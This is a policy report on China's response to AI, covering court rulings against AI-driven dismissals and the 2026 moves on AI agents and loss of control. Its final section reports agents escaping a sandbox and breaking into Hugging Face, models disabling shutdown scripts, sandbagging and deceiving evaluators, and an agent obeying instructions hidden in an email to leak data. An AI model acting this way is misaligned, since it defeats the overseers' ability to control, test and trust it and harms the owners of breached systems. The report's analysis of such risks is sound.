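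Most economists who have commented on the overall job market blame the economy. Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics told The Wire China that China now relies more on exports for growth, and industry needs fewer workers than the rest of the economy to produce the same output. Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, also attributed young people's difficulties mostly to the slowdown, Yang reports in *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*. He was more worried that algorithms would quietly push down wages and make workplaces less safe.

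Chinese employers have also had less reason than American ones to replace office staff. The average office worker earns 93,190 yuan ($13,700) a year, and fewer than a quarter of workers have white-collar jobs. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group visited dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 and found all of them introducing AI, but saw no sign of the resulting job losses in national statistics. She said emerging urban industries account for less than 10% of GDP. The Wire China calls politics the biggest factor, given the Party's stake in people's livelihoods.

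The weak economy therefore explains most of the unemployment so far. It explains less well why hiring has fallen in editing and design while demand for AI skills has risen, or why the number of live-action short dramas fell by about three-quarters in a year. The weak economy and AI also reinforce each other, since a company with falling revenue has more reason to try to produce the same output with fewer people. Vincent Chan, a strategist at the investment advisory firm Aletheia Capital, said AI had hardly begun to affect the weak job market of the past year or two, and expected the problem to become more serious once it did.

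Workers have few ways to organise against these changes. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions has about 300 million members, but it is part of the Party apparatus and has to support the spread of AI, as ChinaTalk points out. Company unions often act more like personnel departments. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved. An employee who loses a job to AI can still take the employer to labour arbitration and then to court.

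## Summer 2025 to summer 2026: the government and the courts turn against AI layoffs

Some workers who lost their jobs to AI went to arbitration and then to court, and several won. Arbitrators in Beijing and judges in Hangzhou and Guangzhou found that an employer cannot dismiss people merely because it has started using AI to do their work. Officials publicised the cases as a warning to other companies. The human resources ministry had reportedly been telling employers something similar in private since late 2025.

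### How officials came to worry about jobs

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes two informal surveys of about a dozen people who help shape government rules and company policy. He asked them to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific", but the jump is large, and official documents changed in the same direction.

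Sheehan thinks officials were calm for so long because of their own experience. A person of 60, about the average age of a senior leader, has lived through decades of upheaval, including the loss of 25 million jobs at state companies between 1998 and 2001. That person has also seen GDP per person grow 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. Sheehan guesses that officials expected growth to absorb the disruption from AI too.

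Several policy insiders independently told Sheehan that a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously. In June of that year, as Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service in the city, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. Two weeks later a Baidu car hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no record of this. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the authorities froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and new cities for several months afterwards.

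The concern reached the top leadership in summer 2025. Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member who ran the economic planning agency until 2023, asked the country's biggest employers how AI could affect their workforces, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. The employers included technology companies, banks and carmakers. Some replied that AI could create jobs over the next several years, but that full adoption could eliminate 30% or more of their existing roles. One source said the vice premier seemed shaken.

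The newspaper did not name its sources for this account, and government spokespeople did not respond to its questions. Sheehan had also heard that He was personally worried and had commissioned a study, but treated this as a rumour. The two accounts support each other only if they come from different people. The 30% figure is some employers' estimate of the share of existing roles they could lose under full adoption, and it excludes any new jobs.

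According to the same report, the human resources ministry told employers in late 2025 not to dismiss staff as they adopted AI. It directed the message particularly at technology firms, which tend to have younger workforces. Companies already needed regulators' approval for large layoffs, but officials now also asked them to explain the cuts and, in some cases, to prove that AI was not the cause.

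The public documents were milder. In the AI+ Opinions of August 2025, the State Council called for "employment risk assessments" of AI applications. A few months later a standards group finished a national standard with guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI, but companies did not have to follow it. In January 2026 the ministry promised a policy on AI and employment. The State Council's General Office published guidelines that October, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*.

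### When the law allows a dismissal

An employer in China needs a legal reason to end an employment contract. The main ones are the employee's consent, misconduct, incompetence and major unforeseeable changes (Caixin Global, 2026). Companies that replaced staff with AI have relied on unforeseeable change, which Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law describes as a "material change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform.

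CBL Translations, a translation firm that publishes guides to Chinese employment law, breaks the test into four conditions:

1. The change came after the parties signed the contract, and neither of them could have foreseen it.
2. It came from outside the company and was beyond the company's control.
3. It made all or most of the original terms impossible to carry out.
4. The employer first negotiated a change to the contract, offering a post with comparable duties and pay.

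If the negotiations fail, the employer may dismiss the person with severance and either 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. Qualifying changes typically include a natural disaster, or a move or shutdown forced by a change in government policy. Adopting AI usually fails the second condition, because the company decides when to introduce the software and whose work it will do.

Employers have other legal ways to cut jobs. Under Article 36, employer and employee can agree to end the contract. Article 41 covers larger redundancies, generally of 20 or more people or at least 10% of the workforce, and requires the employer to consult staff and report its plan to the labour authorities. The permitted grounds include "major technological innovation", as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, so the legislature expected some companies to cut jobs because of new technology. If the Wall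 Street Journal's sources are right, officials now discourage cuts that Article 41 may allow.

Most of these disputes are about money. Severance is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. Chinese lawyers call this amount N. An employer pays N plus one month's pay for a lawful dismissal without notice under Article 40(3), and 2N for an unlawful dismissal.

| Years of service | Lawful dismissal without notice (N+1) | Unlawful dismissal (2N) | What the employee gains by winning |
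|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months' pay | 2 months' pay | Nothing |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 4 months' pay |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 10.5 months' pay |
| 15.5 | 16.5 | 31 | 14.5 months' pay |

An employee of long standing has a strong reason to sue, while someone in a first job has almost none.

### The map-data collector in Beijing

Liu, whom the authorities identified only by surname, joined a technology company in Beijing in July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and abolished his department. Late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3).

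Liu went to arbitration, which Chinese workers must generally try before they can sue. The panel found the dismissal unlawful and, according to Stephen G., ordered the company to pay him 791,815 yuan ($113,956). If the panel counted 15 and a half years of service, his salary was about 25,500 yuan a month. The company challenged the award in court and lost twice, Taylor Wessing reports.

The panel reasoned that the company had adopted AI voluntarily in order to compete. According to Huanqiu, the panel described the dismissal as an attempt to shift the normal risks of technological change onto the worker. The company also failed to prove that it had discussed a different post with Liu before dismissing him.

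The foreseeability argument is the weaker part of the decision. When Liu signed his contract in 2009, hardly anyone could have predicted that AI would collect map data. The panel answered that companies should expect technology to change, even if they cannot know which technology will arrive. By that standard almost no invention would count as unforeseeable, so employers could rarely use Article 40(3) after modernising.

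Beijing's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year. It advised employers to try renegotiation, training and internal transfers before dismissing anyone, and not to justify a dismissal simply by citing a change in circumstances.

### The quality-control supervisor in Hangzhou

Zhou, 35, supervised the checking of a large language model's answers at a financial technology company in Hangzhou. In January 2025 the company offered him a lower-level job that would cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him.

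The company at first blamed the economy and a reduction in project staff, and said only during arbitration that AI had taken over the checking, according to World Journal's *「負責AI的主管被AI幹掉了」 杭州公司裁員 法院這樣判*, which draws on reporting by the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekly. Zhou's lawyer said that his post had existed only because of AI, and that his own work had in effect eliminated it.

The arbitration panel ruled for Zhou. The company sued in August 2025, lost in a district court, and lost again on appeal at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. It had already paid him 311,695 yuan and had to pay another 261,695 yuan, about $38,000. The total is exactly 2N for 11 and a half years of service, which supports Southern Weekly's report that Zhou joined the firm in 2013. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, based on the court's file, gives November 2022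 as his start date, which may be when he moved to the branch that dismissed him.

The judges gave several reasons, and these would not all help the next worker equally:

- **The law.** Judge Shi Guoqiang said that "objective" changes are events such as mergers and transfers of assets. He found that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.
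- **The evidence.** The company never produced its restructuring plan or showed how AI was doing Zhou's work, and relied mainly on oral statements.
- **The offer.** A new post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.
- **The technology.** The court believed that AI had not yet reached the point of truly replacing a worker's post, according to UDN's *工作遭AI取代真的發生了！金融科技陸企主管怒告公司 獲賠120萬元*.

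An employer with better records and a fairer offer could overcome the objections about evidence and pay. The judgement about technology will become harder to defend as models improve. The legal argument that a company chooses to adopt AI would still protect workers, however capable the software is.

### How far the rule goes

Arbitrators and courts disagreed about a layoff in Guangzhou. A technology company abolished the job of a graphic designer surnamed Wei after more than three years, saying that AI tools could do his work, and paid him about 41,000 yuan ($6,000). The arbitrators sided with the company, according to China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026). Two courts then ruled for Wei and awarded him another 35,000 yuan. The company still employed designers for complete projects, and it could not prove that it had offered Wei one of those posts, which he told the court he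 would have taken.

Judge Chen Shiyuan declined to turn this into a general ban. She said in Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？法官详解* (2026) that courts must look at the particular industry and job. AI could count as a change in objective circumstances if replacement had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The job would also have to be permanently gone, with no prospect of keeping the worker through training or a transfer. CBL Translations gives the example of a regulation that allowed only fully automated companies to operate, and expects such cases to be extremely rare.

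The Guangzhou court publicised Wei's case in June 2026, but Sixth Tone had already mentioned a 2024 ruling there in favour of a graphic designer. If these are the same dispute, fewer cases have been publicised than the news coverage suggests.

Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions, whereas courts in the United States and Britain often do. Only the "guiding cases" selected by the Supreme People's Court have formal weight, and judges are supposed to consult them. The labour bureau in Beijing and the court in Hangzhou published their cases as "typical" ones (典型案例), which have a lower status, so Scanlon's comparison of such cases to precedent overstates their force. A lawyer quoted by Stephen G. expected the Beijing decision to serve as a reference in the city and perhaps to influence arbitrators elsewhere, especially in the north. CBL Translations describes Beijing as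 strict, Shanghai as more lenient and Guangdong as somewhere in between.

Publicity may matter more than legal status, because it shows arbitrators which outcome officials approve of and personnel managers what a dismissal might cost. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told the New York Times that people were now far more willing to use the law (reprinted in The Star as *Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, 2026). The Hangzhou court's white paper reported 12,359 new labour disputes in the city in 2025, up 61.68% in a year. It said that disputes involving AI and big data were growing, but most of the total were ordinary disputes over jobs and pay.

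Workers still have to enforce their rights themselves. Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing, considers Chinese law to some extent more protective than German law. But Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, doubts that the state has the capacity or the interest to enforce it rigorously, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Zhou waited more than a year for his final ruling. Other workers may never file a claim because they fear that an arbitration record will put off future employers. Commenters on the question-and-answer site Zhihu also said that an employer that loses pays little more than it might have owed anyway. The table of severance costs supports this for workers with short service, but not for someone like Liu.

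### Optimism at the March 2026 parliament

China's parliament held its annual session between the publication of the Beijing and Hangzhou cases. Ministers there presented AI mainly as a source of work and planned for a "job-creation" effect over the next five years. Wang Xiaoping, the minister of human resources, said China would "actively leverage" AI to create jobs for the year's university graduates, according to The Indian Express. Her ministry had reportedly been warning companies about AI layoffs a few months earlier.

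Officials promised better measures to support employment as AI developed in the government work report, and the new five-year plan contained a brief commitment to address the technology's effect on jobs. Some deputies wanted more, and according to UDN, one proposal would require companies above a certain size to file an employment impact report before replacing workers with AI on a large scale, much as builders file environmental assessments. The report would cover how many jobs were affected, when they would be cut and what would happen to the staff.

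Shujing He of Plenum judged that spreading AI was a higher priority for the government than preventing job losses. She added that the optimistic language left officials room to respond if the damage became clearer. It also suited their wish to avoid alarm. Sheehan notes that the Party has begun to worry about the public's fear of losing jobs as well as the losses themselves. A state newspaper called for "technological anxiety" to be kept under control.

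Other economists were less hopeful. Alicia Garcia-Herrero of the investment bank Natixis expected automation to push down wages and raise youth unemployment, and thought people could not cope without some kind of universal basic income. Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, wrote that new technology often destroys jobs before it creates new ones, and destroys more than it creates.

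Two executives at state companies, which are known for secure employment, also told the state broadcaster during the session that AI would lead to huge restructuring at their firms. But one of them, the chairman of Changan Automobile, thought AI would revive the car industry.

### Quiet layoffs

Companies adapted by cutting jobs less visibly. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) reported in June that, to maintain stability, firms were avoiding mass layoffs while AI tools replaced roles. The law also gives companies a reason to keep cuts small, because a large company that dismisses fewer than 20 people at a time, and less than a tenth of its workforce, does not have to follow the procedure for mass redundancies or report a plan to the labour authorities.

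Many job cuts involve no dismissals. Stephen G. describes companies that let people leave without replacing them, use short-term contracts, or hire workers through agencies. Contractors are even easier to drop. For example, the music platforms that stopped paying outside staff to sort songs had no employment contracts with them to break. When the law protects only a firm's own employees, the firm will tend to replace outsiders with AI first.

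Personnel managers at some technology companies told the Wall Street Journal that they had cut staff in roles where AI had proved highly capable. They had changed other roles so that software handled repetitive tasks and employees spent more time with customers. An executive at one listed technology company told The Wire China that each department there now decides whether to spend its budget on employees, AI tools or computing power. A department head who chooses software may leave the next vacancy unfilled, so there is no dismissal for an employee to contest.

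An employer can also hide that AI is the reason for a dismissal. Zhou's company did so at first, and The Wire China suggests that others could too. The employer would still need another lawful ground, and a judge could ask for evidence of it, but most workers never get their case before a judge.

It is hard to tell how many jobs have been lost this way. Almost half of China's listed companies reduced their workforces in 2025, according to Aletheia Capital, but they had many other reasons. The carmaker BYD cut 100,000 jobs that year during a price war. Shen Yan, an economist at Peking University, expects continuous small cuts to replace single large layoffs as the norm. If she is right, the usual warning signs, such as a big employer announcing thousands of redundancies, will appear late or never.

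### Protecting staff and hiring the young

Critics worry about the effect on people who do not yet have a job. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in *China is planning for AI's job shock. America isn't* (The Straits Times) that companies may become more cautious about hiring if they cannot easily cut jobs later. AI seems to threaten entry-level work first, and millions of graduates are competing for office jobs. Protecting current employees could therefore divide the workforce into insiders with secure jobs and outsiders trying to get in.

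The evidence on entry-level hiring is mixed. Personnel managers told the Wall Street Journal that companies had become less willing to hire and train inexperienced people. John Xie, who co-founded a software company in Guangzhou, said that after a few weeks of preparation his AI agents could replace interns and staff with up to two years' experience. On the recruitment site Boss Zhipin, however, entry-level posts have held steady at about 7% of all advertisements. According to the analytics firm Revelio Labs, job advertisements in China have been falling regardless of how exposed the jobs are to AI. That conflicts with the study of 752.6 million advertisements, which found steeper declines in exposed occupations. Neither finding shows that firms avoid young people because of the rulings.

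The severance rules also weaken the objection. A company that hires a graduate and unlawfully dismisses the person a year later owes two months' pay, the same as for a lawful dismissal without notice. The rulings raise the cost of removing people like Liu and Zhou much more. Firms could respond by hiring fewer people who might stay for decades, or by ending contracts before the cost builds up. But AI gives firms a more immediate reason to turn graduates away, with or without the rulings, because it can do much of the simple work that juniors used to learn on.

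Thorbecke supports the Chinese approach with reservations. She considers lawsuits over individual dismissals too weak for a shock of this size, but argues that slowing the transition matters even if it is not a long-term solution. She also wants companies to disclose AI-related job cuts, because governments cannot manage job cuts they do not measure. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow the transition and give themselves time.

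The value of that time depends on how officials use it, and they favor retraining. In April 2026 a senior official announced free courses for skilled workers and AI training for graduates. Sheehan doubts that training will be enough, and notes that the "safety net" described in state media includes no redistribution of money. Xi has warned that "welfarism" makes people idle. Bai Guo, a professor at the China Europe International Business School, expects few new jobs to emerge and thinks the government will have to redistribute income.

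Friedman sees a contradiction in the government wanting to dominate AI industries but objecting when companies use AI to replace workers. Scanlon thinks the conflict suggests that China may adopt AI more slowly than many Americans assume. An industry representative told her in November 2025 that Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government was pressing it to protect couriers.

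For now the government has put much of the cost on employers. Sheehan suggests this may work better in China than elsewhere, because Chinese manufacturers are so strong in global supply chains that some could afford to keep workers they no longer need. But the publicised cases involve a map-data collector, a fintech supervisor and a graphic designer. Their employers sell software and services, so manufacturers' strength in global trade would not help them pay for staff whose work AI has taken over.

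## 2026: escaped agents, the third safety framework and talks on human control

While courts were ruling on AI layoffs, regulators were turning to AI agents that act beyond their instructions. TC260's safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 had treated loss of control mainly as a risk from future systems. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named it as a risk of agents already in use. By September TC260 was citing cases of models that had resisted shutdown, deceived their testers and broken into outside computers. China also opened talks on AI with the United States, although its state media attacked American calls for a slowdown.

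### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued implementation opinions on the use and development of AI agents (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见). According to CNA, the document lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks. The phrase suggests failures in everyday use rather than the 2024 framework's scenario of an AI that copies itself and seeks power.

An AI agent can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers, because unlike a chatbot it has access to email, payment systems or company databases. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*, a legal analysis of the policy, gives several examples, none of which requires an AI with goals of its own. A customer service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its owner gave it too many permissions. A programming agent runs commands that delete a database. Another agent follows instructions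 hidden in an email and sends customers' data to the attacker.

The three agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the refund example, the company would have to notice the payments, interrupt the agent, prevent further refunds and get the money back. Developers should also guard against data poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in the data an AI learns from or consults. They should tell users what an agent has decided on its own, and users should keep the final say.

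The last demand is hard to meet. Agents save time by acting without asking, so one that stops for approval at every step loses much of its value. A person's approval can also fail to prevent harm. Mondaq describes a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice. The manager, who has the final say, approves it because the explanation sounds convincing, and the money is lost.

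The policy has limited legal force. CNA describes its contents as rules that developers must follow, but opinions mainly instruct officials, and Mondaq calls the text a policy document. Companies are still liable under existing laws. If an agent leaks customers' data because nobody limited its permissions, the company may face penalties under the data laws and claims for breach of contract.

A mandatory national standard would go further, because companies must comply with it by law. China had begun drafting one on agent safety by September, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 has done some of the groundwork in a 90-page research report, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and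 identifies 11 security threats. Most are near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as showing some concern about losing human control.

### Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

In May 2026 Sheehan told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it. He was describing the period before Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that its American developer, Anthropic, withheld it from the public that spring.

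The leaders soon spoke more directly. In June Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents and hazards. Li also spoke of job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses.

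In July Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and other Chinese statements. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to jointly stop the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to stress China's willingness to cooperate.

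Xi had asked the Politburo for most of the same systems in April 2025, but he had not yet spoken publicly of loss of control. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies the July speech as his first known use of the term specifically about AI. He had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

Contributors to DigiChina's forum were cautious about what Xi meant, because Chinese officials use "control" in several senses. They thought "loss of control" probably meant AI systems that misbehave, but were not sure that China's leaders shared researchers' concerns about alignment.

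Li's speech and the May policy came before the year's most serious agent incident, so officials were already worried when it happened. The incident gave them a real case to point to.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the Kimi K3 test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the sandbox, an isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models.

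Chinese coverage treated the case as an argument for international rules. Sina's news report *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) based its account on a briefing that a United Nations scientific panel on AI had published on 21 September. According to the report, the agents escaped their isolation, deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Its headline translates as "How can countries work together to guard the boundary when AI 'crosses the line'?" This framing suits Beijing, which wants the UN to lead on AI governance.

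Chinese companies also had reason to mention the case, because Hugging Face said it had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Hugging Face said it chose the model because more tightly restricted American ones had been less useful for the work. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect and adapt open-weight models for defence.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside, according to CNA. Wang's description matched events from about seven weeks earlier almost step by step.

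By then a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, had also got past a sandbox, but reports differ on whose test it was. A Reuters report published by CNA cited unnamed researchers as saying that in August the model bypassed a testing sandbox of the British government's AI Security Institute. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing, citing the American company Frontier Security.

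Both accounts could be right if Frontier Security ran the test in a sandbox that the British institute had built. The institute publishes testing software for others to use, but neither article gives this explanation. In both accounts, foreigners discovered the problem. Neither describes Kimi K3 entering anyone else's systems afterwards, so the case is much less serious than the one at Hugging Face. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters.

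Outside evaluators also found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to the title of a May 2026 report listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI's staff reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Chen Yixin on American models

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article published on 13 September that leading American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to CNA. He wanted China to strengthen all areas of AI security.

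China's first official response to Mythos was sceptical, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Four months after the May summit, the head of China's main civilian intelligence service was treating Mythos as a threat.

Chen warned about enemies using powerful models, and Wang about models acting by themselves. TC260 connected the two dangers in its third framework, where it wrote that uneven progress in AI was upsetting the balance of cyber power between countries and that agents might attack systems without being told to.

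### Framework 3.0: from scenario to cases

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, the opening day of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The committee drew on 26 research institutes, universities and companies.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can predict and control. In 2025 it had imagined a sudden future leap in intelligence, but it now describes a process already under way.

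Loss of control now appears in several parts of the framework.

| Part of the framework | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|
| Preface | Self-improving AI, which may outrun human prediction and control |
| Governing principles | Loss of control over agents' behaviour, as a "prominent" risk |
| Risks inherent in models | Models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |
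| Risks to cybersecurity | Agents with a legitimate task that decide by themselves to attack other systems |
| Derivative risks to society | AI that escapes human control |

The most important change is in the third row. Earlier versions from TC260 listed loss of control among AI's ethical and social effects. The new version also lists deception and disobedience as defects of the models themselves, alongside invented facts and weak safety training. Developers are responsible for such defects, so they can no longer treat the problem as a distant philosophical question.

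The principle on preventing loss of control also changed. Its final sentence calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that ensures AI is always under human control. Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai two months earlier. This was much faster than with the algorithm rules, which took about four years to adopt a leader's phrase, but the framework is only guidance.

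#### Models that deceive their testers

A box in the section on model risks describes three kinds of unexpected behaviour. TC260 attributes them to industry reports and names no company:

- After a user told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
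- Some models that wanted better test scores exploited flaws in their environment, broke out of isolation and invaded real systems outside.

The last description closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion. The drafters do not specify whether the behaviour in the first occurred in a laboratory experiment or in ordinary use, so readers can't tell how common it is.

TC260 concludes from these cases that people may be unable to control a model, interrupt it or trust its safety tests. Unreliable tests are especially awkward for China, because it relies on tests before launch to approve chatbots. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and still cause harm afterwards.

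Officials admit that testing has gaps, though they emphasise other ones. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, told the state broadcaster regular professional testing was still needed for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails (央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Another official specialist, Li Yangchun, described a combination of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Using several testers makes deception harder, but a model that detects tests in general could deceive them all.

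#### Grading risks

TC260 kept the 2025 version's method of grading risks by use, intelligence and scale. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, lists the five-level scale as new, but that scale also dates from 2025. The new version puts more emphasis on applying the method. The framework is supposed to lead to national standards and then to detailed rules for each industry, which companies are to use to grade their own systems.

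TC260's own examples show a weakness in this method. Intelligence is one of the three criteria, so a model that hides its abilities would get too low a grade and weaker controls than it needs.

#### The appendix on agents

The framework has three appendices, and the longest, at nine pages, is a new scheme for managing the risks of agents. According to OhmyNews, it covers an agent's whole working life:

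1. The operator gives each agent its own identity, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent that took it.
2. The agent receives only the permissions its task requires.
3. A person must approve high-risk operations.
4. When the operator retires the agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and removes any processes still running.

OhmyNews compares the scheme to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. The authorities have already published a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, but the GB/Z prefix means it is guidance.

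These controls suit the failures in the main text's section on agents, such as hijacked credentials, misread instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memory. The refund agent could not have paid anyone if its owner had limited its permissions. The controls would do less against a model that finds an unknown flaw and takes permissions nobody gave it. TC260 acknowledges this problem in its second box, writing that weak sandboxes and monitoring can let abnormal reasoning turn directly into real operations.

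### What the framework leaves out, and what it adds

Framework 3.0 isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). He said agents received so much space because what they do in cyberspace now affects the physical world, whereas in earlier decades people moved real-world activity into cyberspace.

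The binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators can inspect these companies' training data and algorithms. TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving independent evaluators a continuing place inside American companies' laboratories, but no Chinese rule does this.

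This gap matters because the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test before any public release. If agents at a Chinese laboratory did the same, the chatbot rules would not cover the test. The laboratory could be liable for the break-in under the Cybersecurity Law, but only after the damage was done.

The framework is broader than most Western lists of AI dangers. OhmyNews notes that it also covers threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity, and that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. In the main text, TC260 counts export controls by "individual countries" among the risks inherent in AI, a complaint it first made in 2024. The boxes on shutdown and deception show that TC260 fears both technology escaping from humans and technology escaping from the order of state and society, although OhmyNews concludes that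 the first is an American fear and the second a Chinese one.

In its governing principles, TC260 still puts development first, calling AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and asking regulators to leave companies room for mistakes, for example through supervised trials. In the same principles, it calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and for research into shared international rules on catastrophic risks.

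Thorbecke inferred from the English version that the authorities were aiming the document at Western readers. But TC260 also translated the first framework, and it published this one in both Chinese and English at a domestic event, so the translation is weak evidence of TC260's motives.

### "Fearmongering" and Beijing's own warnings

The weekend before the framework came out, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed restraint. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that Amodei described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese officials and state media attacked the proposal in the same days that they issued their own warnings.

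| September 2026 | Replies to the American calls | Chinese warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Global Times calls the proposal a "Cold War playbook" | Chen Yixin warns about American models |
| 14 | China Daily calls it a "coordinated play"; the foreign ministry condemns "fearmongering" | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0 |
| 15 | The foreign ministry says no single country or enterprise can solve the problem alone | The same spokesman asks for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" |
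| 24 | | Xi says at the White House that AI must always be under human control |

Guo Jiakun was the spokesman on both days. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that on 15 September he also said AI was developing "at an incredible speed" and that this made safeguards more urgent.

Most of these statements are consistent, since a government can believe that AI might escape control and still object to three American companies setting the terms. China Daily compared their plan to a club whose members had written the rules before announcing the guest list, and pointed out that a global framework without China would not be global. The complaint has some basis. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy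 Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Lim interprets Beijing's position as a demand for an equal say when countries set the standards.

The weak point in China's approach is that officials have not explained why it would keep up with AI. If AI is accelerating itself and may outrun human control, as TC260 writes, slowing it down is an obvious response. TC260 instead proposes rules that "run alongside" the technology and change with it, which works only if regulators can move as fast. Officials can point to 2023, when companies delayed their public chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, but companies could still train more powerful models during the delay.

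Chen's article makes the refusal harder to explain by safety concerns alone. If American models threaten China's infrastructure, an American slowdown should make China safer. Beijing's hostility makes sense if it expects a slowdown to preserve the American lead, and Global Times expressed that view when it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. Commercial and strategic competition therefore explains part of Beijing's reply. But its fear of losing control of AI appears in too many domestic documents to be only a pretense.

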